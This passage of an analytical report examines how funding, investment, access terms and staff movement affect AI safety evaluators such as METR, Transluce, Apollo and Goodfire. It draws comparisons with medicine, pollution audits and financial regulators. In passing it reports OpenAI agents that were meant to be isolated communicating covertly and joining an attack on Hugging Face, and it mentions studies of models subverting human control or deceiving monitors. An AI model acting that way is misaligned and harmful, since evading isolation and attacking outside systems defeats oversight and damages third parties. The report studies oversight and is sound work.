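A contractual right to edit or block a report gives a funder direct control over it, but such clauses are fairly easy to prohibit and to check for. Transluce accepts no money that would give a funder editorial control or put any research topic off limits. An unrestricted donation by definition comes without such conditions.

Funders can also influence the field by choosing whom and what to support. In 2025 Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas of technical AI safety. It marked eight areas as favourites and three as areas where proposals would face a high bar. Among the interpretability topics, practical applications of white-box methods were a favourite, more transparent model designs faced the high bar, and benchmarks for comparing interpretability methods were in neither group.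 Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list was biased towards areas its grant evaluators knew. Two of the program officers now on the team are former safety researchers, one of whom worked on interpretability, so their preferences are at least informed.

These funding choices affect what a judge can draw on. In the Mythos 5 case, for instance, a judge would want to know how often a natural language autoencoder raises a false alarm, which is a question for benchmark research more than for work on applications. If funders consistently prefer new uses of a tool to tests of its reliability, few of the many experts who can run the tool will have measured its errors.

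A funder can change the balance of opinion in a field by choosing which grants to renew, even if no researcher changes their mind. In an invented example, half of 100 research groups are sceptical of interpretability evidence, and a funder renews 80% of the believers' grants and 60% of the sceptics' in each round. After three rounds, about 26 groups of believers and 11 groups of sceptics remain, so the sceptics' share of the field has fallen from 50% to 30%. Evidence that individual researchers report honestly therefore wouldn't rule out a funding bias in the field as a whole.

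Funding can also influence research through self-censorship. A researcher whose grant is about to end may soften a conclusion or delay an awkward paper, even if the funder has asked for nothing. Researchers can face this pressure often. Bau's laboratory received four grants between April 2022 and the end of 2024, and in a separate call for work on capability evaluations, Open Philanthropy expected projects to last between six months and two years. Outsiders cannot see what a researcher decided not to write, and no one has measured how common this is in interpretability. The pressure should be weaker where a group has several funders who want different things. Transformer reported that in October 2025 Coefficient acknowledged holding a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropy and urged other donors to correct its blind spots.

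Schmidt Sciences is one of the few alternatives. Its *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offered $300,000 to $1 million per project. Because Schmidt was an early investor in Anthropic, this funding diversifies the funders' research preferences more than their financial interests. Public research grants would do more to diversify those interests.

### Evidence from medicine

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review for the medical evidence network Cochrane, pooled findings from 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies had favourable results and half had favourable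 conclusions, the rates for sponsored studies would be about 64% and 67%. The estimate for harms was too imprecise to show a difference.

The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, such as how patients were allocated to treatments, and better on blinding. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). Choices about what to compare and how to word the conclusion would explain this pattern better than falsified data would. Interpretability disputes are often entirely about wording. For example, Anthropic used both "weakly suggested" and "indicate" to describe similar evidence about the same model.

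The figures from medicine can't be applied directly to donations. In medicine the sponsor usually makes the product under test and often designs the study, so the nearest equivalent in AI is a developer that pays for an evaluation of its own model. An unrestricted gift from an employee is a weaker tie, and its effect is probably smaller. Some of the difference in results may also not be bias, because companies may sponsor trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work. No comparable study of AI evaluators exists.

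### Whether a charity in between cuts the tie

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that passing an AI company's wealth through a charity does very little to make the evaluator it funds independent. He criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations established by Transluce. The Forum had just published an open letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman mapped the links between AI companies, charities and the Forum's members. In his summary, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities start evaluators, and staff move among all three. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they will do the most good and that also has many followers at Anthropic.

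Bak-Coleman takes his standard from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, under which METR asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust an assessment materially less. He imagines the same arrangement with BP and Shell as the companies and an oil-funded charity in the middle. Few people would accept an environmental inspector with that background. Bak-Coleman expects some to reply that particular donors have given up their shares, but says his concern is the structure and how it looks to the public, regardless of what any individual intends.

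The map is good evidence that the ties exist but weaker evidence of how much they matter, because a line on it may represent a grant that pays a third of an evaluator's salaries or a job that someone left years ago. Bak-Coleman calls the map far from exhaustive. He also doesn't identify an evaluation that came out differently because of a tie, which is the sort of evidence Carpenter and Moss would require before concluding that capture had occurred, but his argument about public trust doesn't depend on such an example.

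The comparison with oil is weaker where gifts are unrestricted, because the recipient can choose its questions and publish what it finds, and the donor cannot take the money back. These terms protect the current year's work well but don't secure next year's gift, so they are most convincing where no donor or group of colleagues supplies a large share of the budget. Transluce's 32% share from Anthropic employees is large enough that an outsider could reasonably give a little less weight to a reassuring verdict on Claude. An unfavourable verdict should get more weight, since Transluce would have reached it against its own financial interest.

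Divestment is a good answer when the donor sells the shares and puts the proceeds into something unrelated, because the donor then has no more financial interest in Anthropic than anyone with an index fund. As far as the public can tell, Moskovitz and Tuna's transfer did only part of this. They could answer much of Bak-Coleman's objection by naming the nonprofit and saying whether it still owns the stock.

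### Donors who want AI to slow down

Moskovitz told The New York Times that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. A donor with that view might welcome evidence of misalignment, whereas the oil comparison assumes that investors want the inspector to find nothing wrong. A researcher who depends on such donors might learn that alarming findings bring in more money than reassuring ones.

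The calls for proposals give this worry some support. Most of the eight starred areas in Open Philanthropy's list concern finding, provoking or preventing bad behaviour, and applicants might have to connect their projects to scenarios in which AI systems acquire goals that conflict with people's. Schmidt Sciences asked for methods to detect and reduce deception. Someone who wanted to show that a well-known sign of deception was a false alarm could apply to either funder, but the project would fit somewhat poorly with the emphasis of both calls. However, Open Philanthropy also wrote that real-world applications of interpretability had so far been limited, which suggests that it did not want only dramatic results.

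Critics on the other side think the same money makes safety groups too gentle. Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Both complaints could be true of different grants. In some disputes, though, a donor's fear of AI and a donor's Anthropic shares favour the same conclusion, so they don't always cancel out. In September 2026 Anthropic adopted the more worrying reading of Mythos 5's behaviour. Judges who wanted to please either Anthropic or a donor afraid of AI would have had a reason to accept that reading, while a sceptic asking for a control group would have had the least to gain.

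## Contracts, investment and access as sources of dependence

By late 2026 Goodfire, the largest interpretability employer after Anthropic in McAleese's table, had ties to two rival frontier developers.

### Goodfire's ties to Anthropic and OpenAI

In April 2025 Anthropic took part in Goodfire's $50 million Series A funding round. In summer 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to work out why the company's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, chief executive Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times. The Information reported the talks on November 16 in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, they discussed a possible acquisition or partnership, and Altman was particularly interested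 in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable without a sale.

On the same day, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its four embedded assessors, evaluators whose staff work inside a developer with access to some internal systems. The other three are Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Goodfire's researchers will use their own platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI said this work is primarily for its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. Such work can still make models safer, since a developer that learns of a problem during training can fix it, but it does little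 to help outsiders judge a dispute.

Several facts that would help weigh these ties are not public. The Information still called Goodfire "Anthropic-backed" in November 2026, which suggests that Anthropic still holds its stake, but the size of the stake and any rights attached to it are unknown. It is also unclear whether OpenAI pays Goodfire, whether it can stop Goodfire from publishing a finding, and whether the two might discuss a sale again.

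Anthropic's investment in Goodfire is probably a weaker source of bias than it sounds. It gives Anthropic a stake in Goodfire, but Goodfire gets no share of Anthropic's profits, so it does not earn more when Claude looks safe. Any pressure would have to come from elsewhere, such as the hope that Anthropic will invest again or become a customer.

A possible sale to OpenAI could have a more direct effect. At a price of $5 billion, an employee who owned 0.1% of Goodfire would receive roughly $5 million, and a damaging verdict on an OpenAI model might make another offer less likely. Goodfire's refusal is some evidence that its leaders don't prioritize a quick sale. But founders can also refuse $5 billion because they expect their company to be worth more later, and a close working relationship with OpenAI would help increase its value.

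In a dispute about Mythos 5, a harsh verdict would embarrass one of Goodfire's investors and might please OpenAI. An outsider can't check whether these interests cancel out. Goodfire also sells interpretability, so a ruling that internal evidence is too unreliable to support a conclusion would damage its product, whichever developer's model was involved.

### The terms OpenAI agreed with its assessors

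*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes excerpts from the company's earlier agreements with outside testers. Testers had to submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. Confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models, the testers' own work product and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI offered to pay every tester, though some declined, and payment never depended on the results.

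The pilot's terms vary between assessors. The table below draws on the assessors' announcements and on the parts of OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Mowshowitz quotes. A dash marks a term that remains unclear.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | — | None, under METR's own policy | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | — |
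| Length | Four months | — | Six weeks | — |
| Access | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Model checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models, their raw chains of thought and selected evaluations | Model internals |
| Who sets the questions | Four claims set at the start | METR, within one training run | Transluce, within OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | —, but the work mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |
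| Redaction | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | — | OpenAI may request it for non-public information | — |
| Use of staff interviews | Only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently | — | — | — |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people will study whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. METR can decide what to look for and run its own experiments, but only within that run.

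Apollo and Transluce have more freedom to describe their working conditions than the 2025 excerpts gave testers. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and if OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested, with OpenAI's answers. It set out the other conditions in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, including OpenAI's right to approve the staff it sends. (OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.)

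These rights let readers see that evidence has been withheld, but don't give them the evidence. Suppose Apollo concluded that a model had tried to deceive its monitors, and OpenAI removed the activations and transcripts behind that conclusion as confidential. Readers would know only that the evidence existed and that Apollo found it convincing, so they would have to rely on Apollo's judgment and therefore on its independence.

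Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disagreements to the committee directly. The committee will therefore see an alarming result and can act on it, but a court or an independent researcher may not see it.

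The rule about interviews could also matter in an interpretability dispute. AISI lacked sufficient information about training when it investigated Mythos 5, and the engineers who built the training environments are the obvious people to ask. If such an engineer told Apollo that an environment had rewarded models for ignoring warnings, Apollo could look for the pattern in the training data and publish the claim if the data confirmed it. Without access to the relevant data, Apollo would need OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish.

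Access for interpretability may be narrower than the table suggests. METR can "sample" checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, but sampling only means having a model generate text and doesn't require access to its activations. Transluce can use some of its own tools on the models available to it, but it hasn't said whether those include tools that read activations. Goodfire is the only assessor whose announced task is to study the internals of OpenAI's models, and its main audience is OpenAI's staff.

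### The dispute over "employee-like" access

After news of the agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic announced that it would host embedded evaluators. Altman then pledged in September that independent evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that standard.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx says that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. Employees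 may also hesitate to report a problem if the company has to know about the conversation first.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a process for getting statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on assurance, said the access covers some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to host them, but he thought the company was retreating from Altman's pledge.

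In September 2026, before the pilot, the AI governance research centre GovAI published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. It recommends continuous assessments of internal monitoring, security controls and model alignment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate concerns. OpenAI's pilot covers some of these areas and gives at least Transluce a way to escalate concerns. But Transluce's six weeks and Apollo's four months fall well short of continuous assessment.

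In early December, Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo, one of the assessors, said publicly that OpenAI had interpreted Apollo's full scope as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and said the company was disappointed by an "attempt to influence decision making" during discussions. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports both statements. Nightingale argued in a memo that the access was insufficient for the claims Apollo was meant to assess. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said that the terms did not meet its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

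Without the full agreement, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI cut the scope or Apollo expected more than OpenAI had offered. Chen's word "initial" leaves room for OpenAI to widen the scope later. Under the current narrow scope, Apollo might find no subversion in one part of one model's training and still know little about the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use.

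### The value of future access

An evaluator that accepts no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be negotiating those details while it writes its report on the pilot.

Game theorists call this kind of situation a repeated game, in which each side chooses its present action with an eye to how the other will respond in later rounds. Suppose an evaluator has found something that a developer won't like. Let *V* be the value of a year's access and *δ* the weight it gives to the following year compared with the present one. If it loses access permanently from next year, the loss is

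*C* = *δV* + *δ*²*V* + *δ*³*V* + … = *δV*/(1 − *δ*)

Suppose publishing a finding raises an evaluator's chance of losing access by *p*, and losing access would harm it by an amount *C*. The expected loss from publishing is then *pC*. If the evaluator stays silent, others may find out, with probability *q*, which would damage its reputation by an amount *R*. The expected loss from silence is therefore *qR*, and an evaluator that cares only about these two losses will publish when *pC* is smaller than *qR*.

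The following numbers are invented for illustration. A year's access is worth 1 to the evaluator and *δ* is 0.8, so *C* is 4. Damage to its reputation is a loss of 10. The evaluator can also soften its wording, which carries smaller risks of losing access and of damaging its reputation.

| Choice | Chance of losing access | Chance of losing reputation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish plainly | 30% | 0% | 1.2 |
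| Stay silent | 0% | 10% | 1.0 |
| Soften the wording | 5% | 3% | 0.5 |

Softening has the smallest expected loss in this example. If the chance of exposure after silence doubled to 20%, silence would become the worst choice, with an expected loss of 2.0, but softening would still have a smaller expected loss than plain publication. A rule that only prevents developers from suppressing reports could therefore leave much of the problem in place. Readers would also struggle to tell softened wording from honest caution.

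The temptation to soften findings is stronger for interpretability than for ordinary testing, because a softened report is less likely to be exposed. If an evaluator reports that a public model gives dangerous answers, thousands of people can repeat the test and notice if the report understated the problem, but almost nobody outside the developer can repeat a measurement on private activations.

But punishing an evaluator can also harm the developer. OpenAI has argued for outside assessors as an alternative to government-led oversight, and it would weaken that argument if it expelled one for an unwelcome finding. METR and Apollo have some bargaining power because few organisations could replace them. The right to disclose refused access also helps evaluators, because it lets the public learn of the refusal. Still, there are only a handful of frontier developers, so an evaluator that loses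 access to one loses a large part of its possible work. Other developers may also become wary of working with it.

The model leaves out honesty, which is a serious omission because staff at these organisations often chose this work out of worry about AI. But it does explain why a clean record of cooperation proves little. If evaluators soften their findings in advance, a developer never has to cut anyone off, and outsiders see the same friendly relationship they would see if there were no pressure.

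### What evaluators have published about their hosts

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report is the best available test. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic and colleagues called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and non-public examples led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Yet their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models had limited capabilities and less because of its safeguards and alignment training.

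A reviewer who only wanted to please a developer probably wouldn't have written this. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, yet METR published a sentence that the company's critics can quote. METR's reason for agreeing is also unflattering, because it will stop applying as the models improve.

However, METR accepted the conclusion that mattered most to Anthropic in this review. Under the model, a dependent evaluator would be more willing to criticise a developer's reasoning than to reject its conclusion. METR may also have accepted the conclusion simply because it was correct, and one review isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Several reviews in which METR rejected a developer's main conclusion would be stronger evidence of independence, but only if some of those conclusions were wrong.

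In August 2026, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by two of its staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. The report found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Less than three months later, OpenAI named METR as an embedded assessor. METR evidently didn't lose its access because of the report, though the attack was already public by then and shutting METR out would have looked bad.

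Apollo's complaint is a harder test because Apollo made it while still negotiating with OpenAI. It shows that dependence on access doesn't always keep an evaluator quiet. If OpenAI widens Apollo's scope, other evaluators will learn that speaking out can work, but if it ends the pilot early, they may raise their estimate of *p*.

These examples show that evaluators sometimes criticise their hosts. They are much weaker evidence about whether evaluators dropped or toned down findings before publication.

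### The Gujarat experiment and other ways to pay

The strongest evidence about changing who chooses and pays an auditor comes from environmental inspection. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit yearly audits, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative for two years, randomly assigning 233 plants to it and leaving 240 under the old system.

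The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter in the air. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

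Some auditing firms worked under both systems, and they reported more truthfully at plants in the new one. The new incentives therefore explain the improvement better than a change of auditors does. But the experiment tested the changes together, so a regulator can't infer from it how well central payment would work without random assignment or spot checks.

Central payment alone would probably help less in AI, because METR and Transluce already refuse developers' fees. It would help most with evaluators that accept such fees or depend on developer-linked donations. A levy on developers could fund the pool if an independent body set the budget and developers could not reduce their payments after a bad report. Governments could pay evaluators from general taxation, but the evaluators would then depend on ministers instead of developers. Insurers and large customers could also pay. They lose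 out if a model is less safe than its developer believes, so they have reason to want accurate reports, but also to keep them private.

Random assignment would reduce an evaluator's incentive to write a gentle report in order to win more work. Gujarat had enough auditors to make this practical, but OpenAI's pilot has four organisations with different skills. A lottery among them could easily assign an interpretability dispute to a team without interpretability experience. OpenAI also approves Transluce's staff in advance, and a developer with a broad right to reject people could undo much of the benefit of random assignment.

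Spot checks would work for some parts of an interpretability finding. A second team with access to Mythos 5 could repeat Anthropic's measurements on the transcript and add the missing control. It couldn't check in the same way whether the model disbelieved what it wrote, because there is no agreed way to measure that. In Gujarat, each disputed reading was of a physical quantity. AI researchers can create a comparable reference by training models to have known hidden behaviours, as *AuditBench* did, and mixing these models into evaluators' work without identifying them. An evaluator's score on such models would be evidence of its accuracy, although a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

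The biggest difference is that a regulator with legal powers required Gujarat's plants to be audited, so a plant that disliked a report could not keep the next auditor out. OpenAI's pilot is voluntary, and the company decides whether to grant additional access. For AI, the counterpart to a central pool of money would be access that the developer does not control. A law or a binding contract could guarantee an evaluator several years of access and let an independent body end it only for a serious breach, such as a leak of model weights. In the invented example above, if this reduced the chance of losing access after an adverse finding from 30% to 2%, publishing the finding plainly would carry an expected loss of 0.08. Softening the wording would still carry an expected loss of at least 0.3 because of the risk to the evaluator's reputation, so the evaluator would do best to publish what it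 found.

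## Movement of staff between developers, evaluators and government

An evaluator can refuse a developer's money and still employ people who used to work for that developer, hope to work there or have close friends there. METR faced such a case in autumn 2026.

### A job offer and an assessment

From August 12 to October 29, METR staff worked at Anthropic to estimate how much faster the company was improving its models. One member of the team had discussed a role with Anthropic and turned down an offer, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work.

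The team was equal to about two and a half full-time people, so one full-time member would have done 40% of the work. The team also had a lot of discretion. It estimated that Anthropic's scores on a benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. It is hard to say which answer Anthropic would have preferred, because a high figure might have attracted investors shortly before the company's shares began trading but might also have alarmed people who think AI is moving too fast.

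Review by a colleague is a sensible safeguard, but outsiders can't check how well it worked. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's reading of that evidence and its handling of the conflict.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that METR still answered "No" to a checklist question about whether any of the evaluation staff simultaneously worked for the company. The checklist comes from AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. METR's answer was accurate, since having a job offer is not the same as working for the company. METR also described the job talks elsewhere in the same report, but a reader who looked only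 at the checklist would have missed them.

### Moves in each direction

METR has hired from at least two of the developers it assesses. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, which credited him under "Evaluations and infrastructure" in a May 2026 report that evaluated OpenAI. Bak-Coleman, who links to Cunningham's own page about the move, points out that the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his recent employment at OpenAI. Joe Benton left Anthropic for METR in 2026 (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Axios). Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. A former employee on such a team would be assessing the work of recent colleagues.

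Consulting can create a similar tie without a change of employer. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated how GPT-4o and other models behave in conversations about mental health. The two subjects differ, so he wasn't checking his own work, but a reader would want to know about his earlier work for OpenAI.

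The Information reported that interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata moved from OpenAI to Goodfire. This creates a similar tie, because Goodfire will now study OpenAI's models.

Researchers also move to AI developers. Jeff Wu, one of three Anthropic authors of the 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues, did his work on it before joining the company, according to a footnote. Joe Carlsmith moved to Anthropic from a funder, Open Philanthropy. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he writes that he had worked at the foundation full-time since early 2019 and would help design Claude's character. He showed the post to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, though he says he speaks only for himself.

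Governments recruit from the same group of experts. Geoffrey Irving came to AISI from Google DeepMind. His AISI colleague Joseph Bloom was at Decode Research when the 2025 review was published.

These examples can't show how common such moves are or which direction is most common. People usually announce a new job but rarely an offer they declined. METR's disclosure is unusual because it revealed an offer that led to no move, and there may be many other such offers that outsiders don't know about.

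### Pay and the hope of a future job

The hope of a new job matters more when it pays much better than the present one. Figures for trainees give some idea of the gap. Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week, or about $200,000 a year. MATS, the best-known charitable programme, pays $1,600 a week plus free housing, so Anthropic's fellows receive about 2.4 times as much in cash.

Shares widen the pay gap for permanent staff. At Anthropic's November valuation, a 0.001% stake in the company was worth $15 million. A nonprofit or government institute has no shares to offer, so it cannot match the total pay even if it matches the salary.

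Embedded assessments also bring evaluators into contact with possible employers. METR's team spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews with its staff. Both sides know that the people who explain a training run to an assessor may later interview that assessor for a job.

The resulting bias should be fairly narrow, because it concerns a particular developer and is probably greatest while job talks are under way or seem likely. An assessor who has declined an offer has less reason to please the company, but may want another one the following year.

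### Shares kept after leaving

A former employee who doesn't want to return may still own part of the company. Someone with $5 million in shares would lose $50,000 by publishing a verdict that lowered the share price by 1%. Shares in one developer can also affect judgments about another, because a harsh verdict on OpenAI's models might help Anthropic win customers.

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they are evaluating. This is a good rule, but people who recently left a developer may find it hard to follow. Many Anthropic employees face limits on selling their shares until spring 2027. If those limits also apply to someone who left for an evaluator in autumn 2026, that person would have to stay off assessments of Anthropic for several months or work on them with a conflict of interest.

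Shareholding is the easiest personal tie to fix, because selling the shares removes it completely. The sale is also easy to verify from brokerage records. Transferring the shares to a relative would be less convincing. Bak-Coleman imagines a founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and sets up an organisation that evaluates it. He argues that no specific prompt in AEF-1's checklist would reveal this arrangement.

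### Exit terms

Many companies ask departing staff to sign confidentiality agreements, and some also ask for non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had used non-disparagement terms with no end date and that staff who refused to sign them could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce the terms and released most former employees from them. Outsiders usually cannot see what a former employee signed, so they have little way to tell whether that person is free to criticise the company.

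A confidentiality agreement is easier to defend, because a developer has good reasons to protect its training methods, but it can still affect a judgment about interpretability. Suppose a former employee knows from confidential internal tests that one of the company's tools often raises false alarms, and she later has to judge a finding that relies on the tool. If she gives the finding little weight because of the tests, she can't tell readers her best reason for doubting it. If she ignores the tests, she'll give a verdict she believes is wrong.

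Exit terms therefore mainly limit what someone judging the evidence can write, whereas shares and job prospects affect which conclusion they would prefer. A developer could solve much of the problem with exit terms by releasing a named person from them for a particular dispute.

### Friends, former colleagues and relatives

Friendships can outlast a job and involve no money. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some developers' staff. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the legal standard for an accountant doing an audit, and that its staff would be assessing their friends or their boss's friends.

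The concern is fair, although SE Gyges is a hostile critic and METR's candour counts in its favour. A reviewer who eats lunch with an interpretability team may find it unpleasant to write that the team misread its own results. She may also have learned over lunch why the team made its choices, which could make her review better informed. A reviewer who left a developer after a quarrel may instead be too ready to believe the worst of it.

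Family ties have come up in one case. Curi reports that a lead outside investigator of the attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety expert who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. By then, the investigators had published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. It would be useful to know when talks about the board seat began, but nothing public suggests that the marriage affected the findings.

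### Evidence from lawyers, patent examiners and credit analysts

Economists call movement between an industry and those who judge it the revolving door, and they have tested two main hypotheses about it. The first is that people go easy on a possible employer in the hope of a job. The second is that future employers reward skill, so people who want to be hired judge more rigorously where others can see it. The studies below all come from law, patents and finance.

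deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, studied 336 trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. The researchers measured the share of losses that the SEC collected as damages, the likelihood of criminal proceedings and the likelihood that the SEC would name the chief executive as a defendant. All three were higher when the lawyer left to join a law firm that defended clients charged by the SEC, as IR Magazine reported. Overall, the study supports the rigour hypothesis, although the researchers also found some evidence of lawyers seeking favour.

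The result could also arise because supervisors give the strongest cases to the most able lawyers. Those lawyers would then win more and get better jobs, even if none of them thought about a future employer while preparing a case. How researchers measure the incentive to move is therefore important, and Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"*, calls that measure one of the study's two key elements.

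Tabakovic and Wollmann, in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Their data covered over a million applications and more than 10,000 examiners, about 1,000 of whom left to join law firms, according to a summary by the law firm Boult.

That finding could also reflect deserved grants rather than leniency, since an examiner might join a firm because it files unusually good applications. To test this, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at other firms near the one that hired the examiner, leaving out any that later hired the same person. An examiner who wants to live in a particular city has reason to please several employers there, and the nearby firms received much of the same leniency. The effect was also strongest in years when firms were hiring examiners and weaker in recessions,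 which the quality of applications would not easily explain.

The closest comparison with AI evaluation may be credit rating, in which an analyst judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who left rating agencies to work at firms they had rated. The researchers used the ratings of other agencies as a benchmark. In its simplest form, their method computes

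inflation = (*A*₂ − *B*₂) − (*A*₁ − *B*₁)

where *A* is the rating from the analyst's agency, *B* is the benchmark agency's rating of the same firm, and the subscripts mark an earlier and a later date. If the two agencies agreed at first, and the analyst's agency rated the firm one notch higher shortly before she went to work there, the estimated inflation is one notch. Any real change in the firm's finances should affect both agencies' ratings and cancel out. The researchers found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before leaving, and found no evidence that they inflated the ratings of other firms.

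Kempf (2015) found some support for both hypotheses among 229 credit analysts who worked between 2000 and 2010. Analysts who eventually moved to investment banks were on average more accurate than others rating similar securities at the same time, but not on securities underwritten by their future employers. ProMarket reported that their accuracy on those securities began to fall during their last year at the rating agency. Kempf later wrote in *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) that optimism about a bank's deal improved an analyst's chance of a job at that bank, though general optimism did not improve the chance of being hired.

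The studies may reach different results because future employers differ in what they gain from leniency. A law firm that defends clients against the SEC can profit from hiring someone who has shown that they know how the SEC wins. A firm that files patent applications gains directly from each patent granted, as does a company from a better credit rating.

### Which hypothesis fits interpretability

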